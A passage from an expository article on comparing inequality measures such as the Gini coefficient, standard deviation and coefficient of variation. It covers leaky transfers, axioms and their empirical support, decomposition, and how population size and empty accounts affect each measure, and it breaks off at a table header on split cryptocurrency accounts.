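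In a large population with a Gini coefficient of 0.4, a gain for the richest person raises the coefficient by about 43 per cent as much as the same gain for the poorest person lowers it. Creedy's conclusion that the Gini coefficient has very little sensitivity to gains at the top therefore seems too strong.

### When part of a transfer gets lost

Losses have the same turning points as gains but the opposite effect, so taking a unit from someone above the turning point and discarding it lowers measured inequality. This has odd consequences for transfers in which part of the amount is lost, which economists discuss using Arthur Okun's image of carrying money in a leaky bucket.

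Lambert and Lanza calculate what fraction of a small transfer must reach the receiver to leave inequality unchanged. For the Gini coefficient, the fraction is (j − k*)/(i − k*), where j is the giver's rank, i is the receiver's rank and k* is the turning point. For the CV, it is (xj − x*)/(xi − x*), which uses amounts instead of ranks. In the group of ten, the people with 4 and 8 units are both below the turning points. If the person with 8 gives a little to the person with 4, a third of the transfer must arrive to keep the Gini coefficient from rising, and 61 per cent to keep the CV from rising.

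If the giver is above the turning point and the receiver below it, the fraction is negative. Inequality then falls even if the whole transfer disappears, and the designer can also take something from the intended receiver. For each small unit taken from the person with 28, the designer could take almost half a unit from the person with 4 and still lower the Gini coefficient, or up to 1.35 units and still lower the CV.

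If both people are above the turning point, the fraction is more than 1. The person ranked ninth could receive almost 1.5 units for each unit taken from the richest, and the Gini coefficient would still fall. Christian Seidl, who found these results in 2001, called them a paradox. Lambert and Lanza find them straightforward once one knows where the turning point is, and the algebra supports their view. The results are surprising only if one expects a measure of inequality to account for waste.

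Creedy considers a measure that does reflect it, the mean multiplied by (1 − G). For two people, this equals three quarters of the poorer person's income plus one quarter of the richer person's. Taking a dollar from the richer person raises this measure if more than a third of it reaches the poorer one, however rich or poor they are. If someone richer than both joins them, the required fraction rises from one third to three fifths, because the weights attached to the first two people's ranks change even though their incomes do not.

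### How one measure can fall while the other rises

A single Pigou-Dalton transfer lowers both measures. With a fixed total, they can therefore move in opposite directions only if some of the total moves from richer to poorer people and some moves from poorer to richer. Suppose the allocation is (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70), and the second-richest person gives 0.01 to the poorest and another 0.01 to the richest. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.500 to 0.495 because the transfer to the poorest crosses two ranks and the transfer to the richest crosses only one. The standard deviation rises from 0.262 to 0.267 because the second-richest person's share is much further from the richest person's than from the poorest person's.

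The same thing can happen on a larger scale:

| Shares | Poorest 1 | Poorest 2 | Poorest 3 | Gini coefficient | Standard deviation of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.260 |

The upper row becomes the lower one when one of the people with 0.5 gives 0.1 to each of the two people with nothing and 0.2 to the other person with 0.5. The gifts to the poor lower the Gini coefficient by 0.15, and the gift to the other rich person raises it by 0.10. The same gifts to the poor lower the variance by 0.035, and the gift to the rich person raises it by 0.040. A designer who minimises the Gini coefficient would therefore choose the lower row, where everyone gets something but one person has 70 per cent, while one who minimises the standard deviation would choose the upper row, where two people get nothing.

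The middle columns of the table show that the Lorenz curves cross. The lower row's curve is higher for the poorest one and two recipients, but lower for the poorest three. If the curves didn't cross, the two measures would agree, because both rank the allocation with the higher curve as more equal when the totals and numbers of recipients are the same.

The Gini coefficient and standard deviation can still rank two allocations the same way when their Lorenz curves cross. The curves for (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1.5, 1.5, 2, 5) cross, but the second allocation has a higher Gini coefficient (0.275 against 0.25) and a higher standard deviation of shares (0.146 against 0.112). On both measures, the poorest person's extra half unit is too small to offset the extra unit that goes to the richest.

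## Which axioms does each measure satisfy, and do people accept them?

Here, an axiom is a rule about how an inequality measure should respond to a simple change in an allocation. Under the transfer principle, for example, a Pigou-Dalton transfer should lower inequality. People can more easily decide whether they agree with such a rule than with a formula, so economists often choose between measures by comparing the axioms they satisfy.

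### Six axioms and four measures

| Axiom | What it demands | Gini | SD of amounts | SD of shares | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two recipients' amounts changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer principle | Every Pigou-Dalton transfer lowers the measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every amount by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
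| Translation invariance | Adding the same quantity to every amount changes nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Replication invariance | Copying every recipient the same number of times changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subgroup decomposability | The measure splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them | No | Its square does | Its square does | Its square does |

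All four measures satisfy anonymity because they depend only on the amounts, not on who holds them. They also satisfy the transfer principle because a Pigou-Dalton transfer lowers both the average gap and the average squared gap without changing the mean.

Doubling every amount doubles the gaps between amounts, the mean and the total. The three measures that divide by the mean or the total therefore stay the same, but the standard deviation of amounts doubles because it divides by neither. Adding 10 to every amount doesn't change the gaps, so the standard deviation of amounts stays the same. The other three measures fall because the mean and total rise.

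Copying every recipient leaves the mean, the average gap and the average squared gap unchanged. The standard deviation of shares still falls, because it is the CV divided by n. Duplicating the four recipients in (1, 2, 3, 4) lowers it from 0.112 to 0.056. The version of the Gini coefficient that divides by n(n − 1) also falls, from 0.333 to 0.286, so both measures fail the axiom that copying should leave inequality unchanged. Not everyone accepts this axiom.

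### Equal additions or equal percentages

The Gini coefficient and standard deviation differ in which kind of growth leaves measured inequality unchanged. Adding 10 units to each person's amount in the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4) lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.05 but leaves the standard deviation of amounts at 1.118. If the amounts double instead, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25 and the standard deviation rises to 2.236.

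Serge-Christophe Kolm made this disagreement famous in the 1970s. His examples included the French wage settlement of 1968, which gave everyone about the same percentage raise. By a relative standard, inequality had not changed. But someone who earned ten times as much as a labourer also got a raise ten times as large, and radicals thought this made France more unequal. Kolm called the relative view "rightist" and the absolute view "leftist". He also described a "centrist" view, on which equal percentage raises increase inequality and equal additions reduce it. The variance divided by the mean behaves this way. It is 0.5 for (1, 2, 3, 4), 1 after doubling each amount, and 0.1 after adding 10 to each of the original amounts.

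One cannot consistently accept scale invariance, translation invariance and the transfer principle together. Halving every amount in (1, 2, 3, 4) and then giving everyone 1.25 units produces (1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 3.25). By the two invariances, this allocation is exactly as unequal as the original. But Pigou-Dalton transfers can also produce it, with the richest person giving 0.75 to the poorest and the second-richest giving 0.25 to the second-poorest, so by the transfer principle it must be less unequal.

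*Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* treats the choice of which invariance to give up as a normative judgement about which changes leave inequality the same. The choice makes no difference when the total and the number of recipients are fixed, because the designer cannot then multiply every amount by the same factor or raise every amount equally. It matters when the total depends on the rule, for example when one rule would produce 10 units and another 50.

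### Splitting inequality between groups

A designer who allocates tokens to two departments may want to know how much of the inequality is inside the departments and how much is between them. For the variance, the answer is exact:

variance = Σ (ng/n) × (variance within group g) + variance of the group means,

where ng is the size of group g and each group mean counts once for every member. The formula works because a person's distance from the overall mean is their distance from the group mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall mean. After squaring, the cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own mean sum to zero.

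The Gini coefficient can be split with a similar formula, but the two parts do not always add up to the whole coefficient. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' Gini coefficients, each multiplied by the group's share of the people and its share of the total. The between-group part is what the Gini coefficient would be if everyone had their group's mean. Here are both splits for (1, 2, 3, 4), for two ways of grouping the people.

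| Groups | Variance within | Variance between | Gini within | Gini between | Gini remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The within-group and between-group parts of the variance add up to 1.25 in every row. For the Gini coefficient, they add up to the full 0.25 in the first row, where everyone in one group is poorer than everyone in the other. In the second row the groups overlap and 0.05 is left over. The gaps between members of different groups are 1, 3, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, but the difference of 1 between the group means accounts for only 4 across the four pairs. This is because the person with 3 belongs to the poorer group but has more than the person with 2 in the richer group. Their gap is subtracted when one compares means but added when one calculates G.

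Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, studied this failure with three people, the smallest population in which the question is interesting. Two people form a group and the third is alone. If one weights groups by their share of income, the Gini coefficient's within-group part should depend only on how the pair divide their joint income. It does when the third person is richer than both or poorer than both, but when the third person's income falls between theirs, it depends on that income too.

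Taking a square root also means that the within-group and between-group parts no longer add up to the total. With the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the standard deviation is 1 within each group and 0.5 between the group means, which add up to 1.5, but the overall standard deviation is 1.118. This is why the table of axioms lists only the squares of these measures as splitting exactly. The square of the CV does so with within-group weights of (ng/n) × (group mean/overall mean)², which usually do not sum to 1. In this example they are 0.32 and 0.72, which sum to 1.04. Komarova notes that two other measures have simpler weights, with the mean log deviation using population shares and the Theil index using income shares.

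Despite the square root, the standard deviation and the CV satisfy a weaker property, subgroup consistency, which is often what a designer needs. The World Bank text *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that if group sizes and means stay fixed, and inequality rises in one group and falls in none, overall inequality should rise. The standard deviation and the CV meet this condition because taking a root does not change the order of two numbers. The Gini coefficient can fail it. Suppose one group has (5, 10, 15) and another has (10, 10), and the first group's allocation changes to (7, 7, 16). The first group's Gini coefficient falls from 0.222 to 0.200, the second group's stays at 0, and both means stay at 10, but the overall Gini coefficient rises from 0.160 to 0.168. So if an office told each department to reduce its own Gini coefficient, the organisation's could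 rise.

Not everyone sees the remainder as a flaw. *The decomposition of inequality reconsidered* proposes a weaker kind of decomposition in which the between-group part compares every pair of individuals from different groups instead of comparing group means. The Gini coefficient then splits without a remainder, because the four cross-group gaps above count in full. But this decomposition doesn't show what would happen if the group means were equal.

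### What singles out the variance and the CV

Several theorems show that only one measure, or one family of measures, satisfies a given short list of axioms. *Why Measuring Inequality by the Variance Makes Sense* (Chakravarty, 2001) proves that among quadratic forms, which are sums of squares and products of the amounts, only the variance satisfies anonymity, translation invariance, the transfer principle and replication invariance.

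Anonymity restricts a quadratic form to a·Σx² + b·(Σx)², since every person's square must have the same weight and so must every product of two people's amounts. Adding the same quantity to every amount leaves this unchanged only if b = −a/n, and the expression then equals a·n times the variance. Replication invariance requires a·n to be the same for every population size, and the transfer principle requires it to be positive, so only the variance remains, up to a choice of units. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the measure is a quadratic form, which someone who prefers absolute gaps to squared gaps has no reason to accept.

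Decomposability is a more natural starting point. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, asked only that one be able to calculate overall inequality from each group's size, mean and inequality value. Even this weak condition forces a measure to be an additively decomposable index or an increasing function of one. The standard deviation qualifies, because it is the root of the variance, but the Gini coefficient does not. In *On a Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks found that the decomposable measures that are also independent of the mean form a family with a single parameter, α:

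GE(α) = Σ ((xi/μ)^α − 1) / (n·α(α − 1)).

When α is 2, this is half the square of the CV. It approaches the Theil index as α approaches 1, and the mean log deviation as α approaches 0.

Choosing the CV over the rest of the family requires a view on how much a transfer should count at different levels. A small transfer changes GE(α) in proportion to the difference between the two people's amounts, each raised to the power α − 1. The CV corresponds to α = 2, the only value for which this effect depends on the gap between the amounts and not on their level. So anyone who wants a scale-invariant, decomposable measure and thinks that transfers should count for more among the poor has to choose a lower α and give up the CV.

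Replacing scale invariance with translation invariance gives a different family of measures. Bosmans and Cowell (2009), in *The class of absolute decomposable inequality measures*, characterised the whole family using a weak form of decomposability, without assuming that the measures change smoothly. The family includes the variance and measures that average an exponential function of each person's difference from the mean. These exponential measures can give more weight to the poor.

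### What singles out the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is not decomposable, but it has another kind of additivity because it attaches weights to ranks. Of the earlier allocations (5, 10, 15) and (7, 7, 16), the first has the lower CV and the second the lower Gini coefficient. If a reform collects half of everyone's amount and, in both cases, pays nothing to the poorest person and 7.5 units to each of the other two, the allocations become (2.5, 12.5, 15) and (3.5, 11, 15.5). The second still has the lower Gini coefficient, 0.267 against 0.278, but it now has the lower CV too. Applying the same reform to two allocations can therefore reverse their ranking by CV but not by the Gini coefficient, provided that nobody is paid more than someone who already had more.

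Any measure with fixed rank weights behaves like the Gini coefficient here. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the whole class. To calculate such an index, take a weighted average of the amounts, giving more weight to poorer ranks, divide it by the mean and subtract the result from 1. (The weighted average can also serve as a measure of welfare.) Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, had already described a family in which one parameter, δ, sets all the weights. The person ranked i from the bottom has the weight

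((n − i + 1)^δ − (n − i)^δ) / n^δ.

With four people and δ = 2, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The weighted average of (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1.875, and 1 − 1.875/2.5 is 0.25, the ordinary Gini coefficient. With δ = 3, the weights are 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64, and the index is 0.375. As δ grows, the weight on the poorest person approaches 1.

Rank weighting alone does not lead to the Gini coefficient, because the weights must also fall in equal steps. Rolf Aaberge of Norway's statistical office offered a reason to choose such weights in *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* (1993), which led to his 2001 article *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings*. In the theory of choice under risk, axioms about preferences between lotteries lead to a formula for ranking them. Aaberge applied this method to Lorenz curves instead of lotteries.

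Three of his axioms are basic: the ranking must cover all curves and be consistent, it must not jump when a curve changes slightly, and it must never rank a curve below one that lies beneath it. The other two are independence axioms, which Wei calls primal and dual. Under primal independence, if one curve ranks at least as high as another, it still does after both are averaged vertically with the same third curve. Vertical averaging takes each fraction of the people and averages the shares of the total that they hold, as the tax and payments do in the last example. Dual independence is the same condition for horizontal averaging, which takes each share of the total and averages the fractions of people who hold it.

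Suppose a fraction a of the people are equally poor and together hold a share b of the total, while the rest are equally rich. Under primal independence, the effect of raising b depends only on how many people are poor, while under dual independence, the effect of raising a depends only on the share the poor hold. The Gini coefficient here is a − b, so a change of one percentage point in either a or b always changes it by 0.01. According to Aaberge, someone who accepts only primal independence cares more about how many people are poor, and someone who accepts only dual independence cares more about how little they have.

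Aaberge argued that primal independence leads to measures with a weight p(u) for each rank u, running from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and that dual independence leads to measures whose weights depend on income shares. A simple case appears to show that only the Gini coefficient belongs to both groups. Suppose a fraction a of the people have nothing and the rest share equally. If equality scores 1 and complete concentration scores 0, every measure with share-based weights gives this allocation a score of 1 − a, while every measure with rank-based weights gives it the average weight of the top 1 − a ranks. For the two scores to agree at every a, the weights above rank a must sum to (1 − a)², so p(a) = 2(1 − a), which are the Gini coefficient's weights, falling in equal steps from poorest to richest.

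The last step of the argument needs justification, because two functions can rank all curves in the same order and still give different scores. More seriously, Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gave a counterexample to each of the two theorems the argument relies on. Wei later illustrated the problem with rankings that multiply the height of the Lorenz curve at u by a weight such as 1/u and integrate the result. With the weight 1/u, the integral is finite because the curve's height at u is never more than u, and the ranking satisfies the basic axioms and primal independence. But the rank weights it implies are p(u) = −log u, which grow without limit towards the poorest, while under Aaberge's theorem the weights must be finite and continuous.

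If a ranking of Lorenz curves satisfies the basic axioms, ranks some curves strictly above others, and obeys both primal and dual independence, it must rank them by the area underneath, which is the ranking the Gini coefficient gives. Wei first repaired this result by adding a regularity condition that he found ad hoc. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, 2026) proves it without that condition.

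Dual independence rules out the weight 1/u. If the curve is written as F(t), the fraction of people who hold the share t, the score is the integral of H(F(t)), where H(x) is the total weight from x up to 1. Wei alters the curve slightly in two separate places. If H is curved, each alteration produces its own curvature in the score, and no rescaling of the scores can remove both. Dual independence doesn't allow this, so H must be a straight line, which means the weight is constant and the score is the area. The full proof derives a score from each independence axiom, without assuming that the ranking comes from an integral, and shows that the two are compatible only for the area.

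The proof is mathematically sound, but how convincing it is depends on the independence axioms. Wei points out that the only egalitarian judgement among the axioms is that a higher Lorenz curve is never worse. The rest are coherence conditions taken from decision theory. Dual independence seems the hardest to defend, because averaging the fractions of people who hold a given share does not correspond to any obvious policy. Someone who accepts only primal independence can still use rank weights that favour the very poorest.

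Han and colleagues took a different route, starting from the average gap before one divides by the mean. They required four things of a measure of spread:

- One can calculate it by drawing groups of some fixed size at random, applying a function to the amounts in each group, and averaging.
- Reversing the sign of every amount changes nothing, so debts are as spread out as the corresponding assets.
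- If two goods go to the same people in the same order, the spread of the combined amounts is the sum of the two spreads.
- Small changes in the amounts cause only small changes in the measure.

The standard deviation fails the third condition. The allocations (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each have a standard deviation of 0.471, which add up to 0.943, but the standard deviation of their sum, (0, 1, 2), is only 0.816. Half the average gap does add up in this example, since it is 0.222 for each allocation and 0.444 for their sum.

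The measures that satisfy the axioms are the expected range of k random draws, divided by k, and weighted sums of such measures. The range is the largest amount drawn minus the smallest. With two draws, the range is the gap between two people, and half its expected value, divided by the mean, is the ordinary Gini coefficient. Three draws give the same value, because the range of three numbers is half the sum of their three gaps. With four or more draws the measures differ from the Gini coefficient, and they give more weight to the largest and smallest amounts as the number of draws grows. For example, the shares (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) have a Gini coefficient of 0.50, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have one of 0.45. With ten draws the values are 0.20 and 0.23, so the second allocation is now the more unequal, as it is by the standard deviation.

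In data on household wealth, Han and colleagues found that China's ordinary Gini coefficient has been close to those of Canada and the United Kingdom since 2010, although the richest 1 per cent hold a larger share in China. With ten draws, China's value rises above the other two and approaches that of the United States. Because of the second condition, these higher-order indices stress both ends of the ranking equally. Donaldson and Weymark's family stresses the bottom, so it is the better choice for a designer who worries mainly about the worst-off.

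### Do people accept the axioms?

In *Measurement of Income Inequality* (1992), Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell used a questionnaire to test whether students accepted the axioms. The 1,108 students, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany, had some training in economics but had not studied inequality measurement. One part of the questionnaire showed pairs of income lists and asked which was more unequal. The other described the same changes in words. In *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, Jancewicz repeated the study with about 130 students in Warsaw and then interviewed ten of them, most of whom had given puzzling answers.

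| Axiom | Numbers, original | Numbers, Poland | Words, original | Words, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance (doubling) | 51% | 42% | 47% | 45% |
| Translation invariance (adding) | 31% | 52% | 35% | 60% |
| Replication invariance | 58% | 51% | 66% | 60% |
| Transfer principle | 35% | 38% | 60% | 55% |
| Decomposability | 57% | 49% | 40% | 27% |

The questionnaire did not test anonymity. Of the axioms it tested, only replication invariance had majority support in every column. When the question used numbers, little more than a third of the students in either sample supported the transfer principle, on which the rest of the theory depends. Students compared (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), in which the third person has given 1 unit to the second. This transfer lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.343 to 0.331 and the variance from 18 to 17.2, but 42 per cent of the students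 in each sample said that the second list was more unequal.

Jancewicz's interviews suggest several reasons for this. Most interviewees had not noticed that the second list came from a transfer. Some saw the first list as more equal because it rises in regular steps, and thought that the transfer left the poorest person further behind. Others agreed with the principle when it was put in words because they pictured a rich person giving to a poor one. When Jancewicz pointed out the conflict between their answers, they reluctantly changed one of them, though one interviewee kept the principle and made an exception for this example.

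The support for decomposability is also hard to interpret. Students compared (4, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 10), then compared the same lists after two people with 7 had been added to each. Amiel and Cowell counted anyone who gave the same answer twice as accepting the axiom. Someone choosing at random among the three possible answers would do so a third of the time, so 57 per cent is weaker support than it looks. The lists are also mirror images around 7, so the gaps between people are the same in both. The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation therefore each give the two lists the same score as each other, both before and after the addition.

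In the original sample, 37 per cent answered both numerical questions consistently with scale invariance, and 17 per cent consistently with translation invariance. In Poland the figures were 16 and 26 per cent. Jancewicz suspects that the Polish students had learned about the variance in their statistics course. Another 9 per cent of the original sample and 24 per cent of the Polish one said that neither doubling every amount nor adding the same sum to each changes inequality. Taken literally, this makes (100, 101, 102) as unequal as (100, 200, 300), since subtracting 99 from each amount and multiplying by 100 turns the first list into the second. Some interviewees had used "the same" to mean "I don't know". When Jancewicz asked them to rank all three lists together, most gave up one of the two axioms.

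Students are not typical of the public, and a confusing question can make an axiom look unpopular. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, reduced both problems by running an online experiment on a representative sample of 1,028 people in France and testing their understanding with four questions. Participants upheld the transfer principle in only 38 per cent of numerical comparisons, rising to 52 per cent among those who answered all four questions correctly. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for only part of the rejection.

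Aymeric and Magdalou also tested a stricter kind of transfer, called "uniform", in which everyone poorer than a recipient must gain as much as the recipient does, and everyone richer than a giver must give as much as the giver does. Suppose four people have 1, 2, 5 and 6 units. An ordinary transfer of 1 unit from the third person to the second gives (1, 3, 4, 6). It isn't uniform, because the poorest person gains nothing and the richest gives nothing. Taking 1 unit from each of the two richest and giving 1 to each of the two poorest is uniform, and produces (2, 3, 4, 5). In 62 per cent of cases, participants agreed that uniform transfers reduce inequality. Among those who passed the test questions, the figure was 67 per cent.

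Every uniform transfer is a series of Pigou-Dalton transfers, so it lowers both the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation. Both measures therefore match the judgments of people who accept only uniform transfers as reducing inequality. They differ from those judgments when a transfer skips the poorest or the richest, because both measures still fall.

When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated the rank weights implied by each person's answers, the median person's weights came close to those of the Gini coefficient. However, a median can fall close to a formula that few individuals follow. Depending on the estimation method, only 10 to 36 per cent of participants had weights that obey the transfer principle at every rank, as the Gini coefficient's weights do.

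An axiom is part of a definition of inequality, so these results can't refute one, even when most respondents reject it. The experiments also asked about the incomes of strangers, with nothing at stake for the respondents, and people may judge food parcels or computer time differently. But recipients who hear that a new rule has reduced inequality will understand the word in their own way, and the evidence suggests that many of them won't see transfers in the middle of the ranking as a reduction.

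## What happens when the number of recipients changes?

Replication invariance was the only axiom that most students in both samples accepted whether it was presented in numbers or in words. The Gini coefficient satisfies it, but the standard deviation of shares does not, so the choice of measure matters whenever groups differ in size or people can join, leave or open extra accounts.

### Copying every recipient

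Adding a copy of every recipient, with the same amount, leaves the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (CV) unchanged but halves the standard deviation of shares, which is the CV divided by the number of recipients, n. The standard deviation of shares is therefore unsuitable for comparing groups of different sizes. For example, it is 0.112 in a team of four with the amounts (1, 2, 3, 4), but only 0.025 in a department of 40 where 20 people have nothing and the other 20 have equal amounts. Multiplying each figure by n gives CVs of 0.447 and 1, which rank the department as more unequal, as most people would expect. The Gini coefficients, 0.25 and 0.50, give the same ranking.

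The Herfindahl index equals (1 + CV²)/n, so duplicating every recipient halves it too. This is an advantage when measuring market concentration, because each firm has less power in a market of eight equal firms than in a market of four.

### Does a person form a pair with themselves?

The formula for G divides by n² because it also pairs each person with themselves, which gives a gap of zero. Another version leaves out these pairs and divides by n(n − 1). For example, if three people have 10, 4 and 3 units, the gaps between them are 6, 7 and 1, which sum to 14, and the mean is 17/3. Dividing 14 by n²μ = 51 gives G = 0.275, while dividing it by n(n − 1)μ = 34 gives 0.412. The second version is always n/(n − 1) times G, which is 1.5 times G for three people and about 1.01 times G for a hundred. This factor is constant when the number of recipients is fixed, so minimising either version gives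 the same allocation.

The sociologists Guillermina Jasso and Paul Allison argued about the divisor in 1979, and a homework exercise at University College London later revived the question. Bowles and Carlin (2023) report in *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality* that students had learned that the Gini coefficient is 1 when one person has everything, but could not reproduce this result in small examples. The usual formula gives (n − 1)/n in that case, which is 0.5 for two people, while the version that divides by n(n − 1) gives 1 for any number of people.

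Gini's own writings don't settle the matter. Sethi, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *On an Apparently Innocuous Difference in Two Versions of Gini's Coefficient*, count thirteen versions of the measure in his work. Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, reports that both disputed formulas appear in Gini's 1912 book and that Gini seems to have preferred the n(n − 1) version for incomes.

Bowles and Carlin prefer to leave out the zero gaps because they want to measure inequality as people experience it. They imagine that each person meets someone else at random every day, so they average only the gaps between different people. If r people share everything equally and the other n − r have nothing, there are r(n − r) unequal pairs, each with a gap of nμ/r. Adding up these gaps and dividing by n(n − 1)μ gives (n − r)/(n − 1), while G is (n − r)/n.

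| Who holds everything, in equal parts | G | n(n − 1) version | Meetings between unequal people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person of 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 67% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.4% |

The upper three rows are copies of one another, so by replication invariance they have the same level of inequality. Bowles and Carlin disagree, because every meeting in the society of two is between a rich person and a poor one, while two in five meetings in the society of six are between equals. They add that the n(n − 1) version would stay at 1 if the three rich people formed one household and the three poor people another, because the equal pairs would then be within households and would not be counted. They see no reason to ignore those pairs when the people live apart.

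Ray (2021), in *Notes on "Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)"*, defends G with cases like those in the lower rows. The n(n − 1) version gives one owner among a million people the same value as one owner among two, and gives two owners among a million a slightly lower value, which Ray finds absurd. Bowles and Carlin reply that in a society of a thousand with two owners, 99.6 per cent of meetings are between equals, so people might well experience it as more equal than a society of two where one person owns everything. They concede that the gaps, where they occur, are far larger, at 500 times the mean instead of twice the mean.

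Their reply shows that "experienced inequality" combines how often unequal people meet with how far apart they are. When one person owns everything, the share of unequal meetings is 2/n and the gap in each is nμ, so the average gap is 2μ for every n. The n(n − 1) version stays at 1 only because the rarer meetings and the larger gaps cancel exactly. Someone who minds frequent small humiliations more than rare large ones, or the reverse, would want a different formula.

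Sethi sets out the choice in terms of axioms that Dominique Thon published in 1982. Both versions of the Gini coefficient satisfy the transfer principle, and in both, a transfer between neighbours has the same effect wherever they are in the ranking. Adding replication invariance leads to G, while requiring instead that the measure have the same range for every number of people leads to the n(n − 1) version. No measure can have both properties and obey the transfer principle. For example, replication invariance gives (0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) the same value, and the transfer principle gives (0, 0, 0, 2) a higher one. The value for (0, 1) is therefore below the maximum for four people, but it would have to equal that maximum if the range were the same, because (0, 1) is the most unequal allocation between two people.

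Sethi also notes that without replication invariance, the n(n − 1) version conflicts with the Lorenz curve. The curve for two owners among a million people lies below the curve for one owner of two, yet the n(n − 1) version gives the first case a lower Gini coefficient. The conflict remains even if the points on the curves aren't joined by straight lines, as long as the curves keep their usual convex shape. Sethi still sees some merit in each version. Two people who share the wealth have to accommodate each other, as a single owner does not, and the rights they agree on may later spread to everyone else.

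### Is inequality already as bad as it can be?

The n(n − 1) version is based on the idea that inequality cannot get worse once one person has everything. Subramanian (2010), in *Variable Populations and Inequality-Sensitive Ethical Judgments*, illustrates this with the Walrus and the Carpenter from *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice prefers the Carpenter, who ate fewer oysters, until Tweedledum points out that he ate as many as he could get. When one person owns everything, the squared CV is 99 among a hundred people and 199 among two hundred. Subramanian sees no reason to count the larger society as twice as unequal when both are as unequal as they can be.

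Subramanian then proves that this idea conflicts with replication invariance. When one person has everything, adding a second, equally rich person should lower inequality, and adding another person with nothing should not raise it. The first condition makes (0, 0, 1, 1) less unequal than (0, 0, 1). Replication invariance makes (0, 0, 1, 1) exactly as unequal as (0, 1). So (0, 1) is less unequal than (0, 0, 1), and adding a person with nothing to (0, 1) raises inequality, which violates the second condition.

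Ray would drop the condition about people with nothing. The worst that can happen in a society of two depends on what is feasible there, and Ray thinks feasibility should not affect a measure of inequality, just as a shopper's budget does not affect their tastes. Ray's choice seems right for a designer who compares groups of different sizes, since a rule that serves one applicant in two leaves out a smaller fraction than a rule that serves one in a thousand. For a small team whose members will compare themselves with one another, the average gap between two different people may be more useful.

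Each version can also be explained to people who don't know the formula. Shorrocks (2026), in *Inequality values as excess shares*, interprets G as the amount by which the richest person's share exceeds an equal share when everyone else has equal amounts. Among ten people, the Gini coefficient is 0.7 if one has 80 per cent and the other nine split the rest equally. Subramanian's rescaled Gini, which equals the n(n − 1) version, can be explained as a cake divided between two people, where a value of 0.4 means that the poorer person gets 30 per cent.

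### Adding recipients who have nothing

A list of recipients often includes people or accounts that hold nothing, and someone has to decide whether they count. Suppose the original recipients make up a fraction f of the enlarged list. The new Lorenz curve is flat over the empty accounts, and then the old curve follows, squeezed into a width of f. The area under it was (1 − G)/2 and is now f(1 − G)/2, so

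new Gini coefficient = 1 − f(1 − G).

If four people with nothing join the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4), the fraction of people with nothing, f, rises to 0.5 and G rises from 0.25 to 0.625. As more people with nothing join, G approaches 1, no matter how evenly the original recipients share.

The standard deviation of shares behaves quite differently. Empty accounts add nothing to the sum of squared shares, so the Herfindahl index H stays fixed. With N accounts in all,

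variance of shares = H/N − 1/N².

The derivative of the variance with respect to N is −H/N² + 2/N³, which is zero when N = 2/H. The variance rises until that point and then falls, and the largest standard deviation is H/2. When four people have equal shares, H = 0.25, so the standard deviation peaks at eight accounts.

| Accounts (four equal holders, the rest empty) | Gini coefficient | Standard deviation of shares | CV |
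|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.108 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.025 | 9.95 |

If the shares are unequal enough, the standard deviation is past its peak before anyone adds an empty account. For example, the shares (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70) have H = 0.525, which puts the peak at 3.8 accounts, and there are already four. Adding a fifth person with nothing lowers the standard deviation from 0.262 to 0.255 but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.60. A designer who could choose whom to list might therefore lower the standard deviation, without making the allocation more equal, by adding people and giving them nothing.

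Subramanian raises the worry that a measure of inequality that rises when a poor person is born implies that the person's existence is bad. One answer, which Subramanian finds coherent but not conclusive, is that a society can be more unequal and still better overall.

### Splitting and merging identities

So far each entry in the list has been a different person. In an anonymous system such as a cryptocurrency, each entry is an account, and one person can open many accounts. According to *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient*, published figures for token holdings often confuse users with accounts.

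Suppose two people hold shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Without any change in what either person owns, they can produce all of these figures:

| What the holders do | Shares by account | Gini coefficient | Standard deviation of shares |
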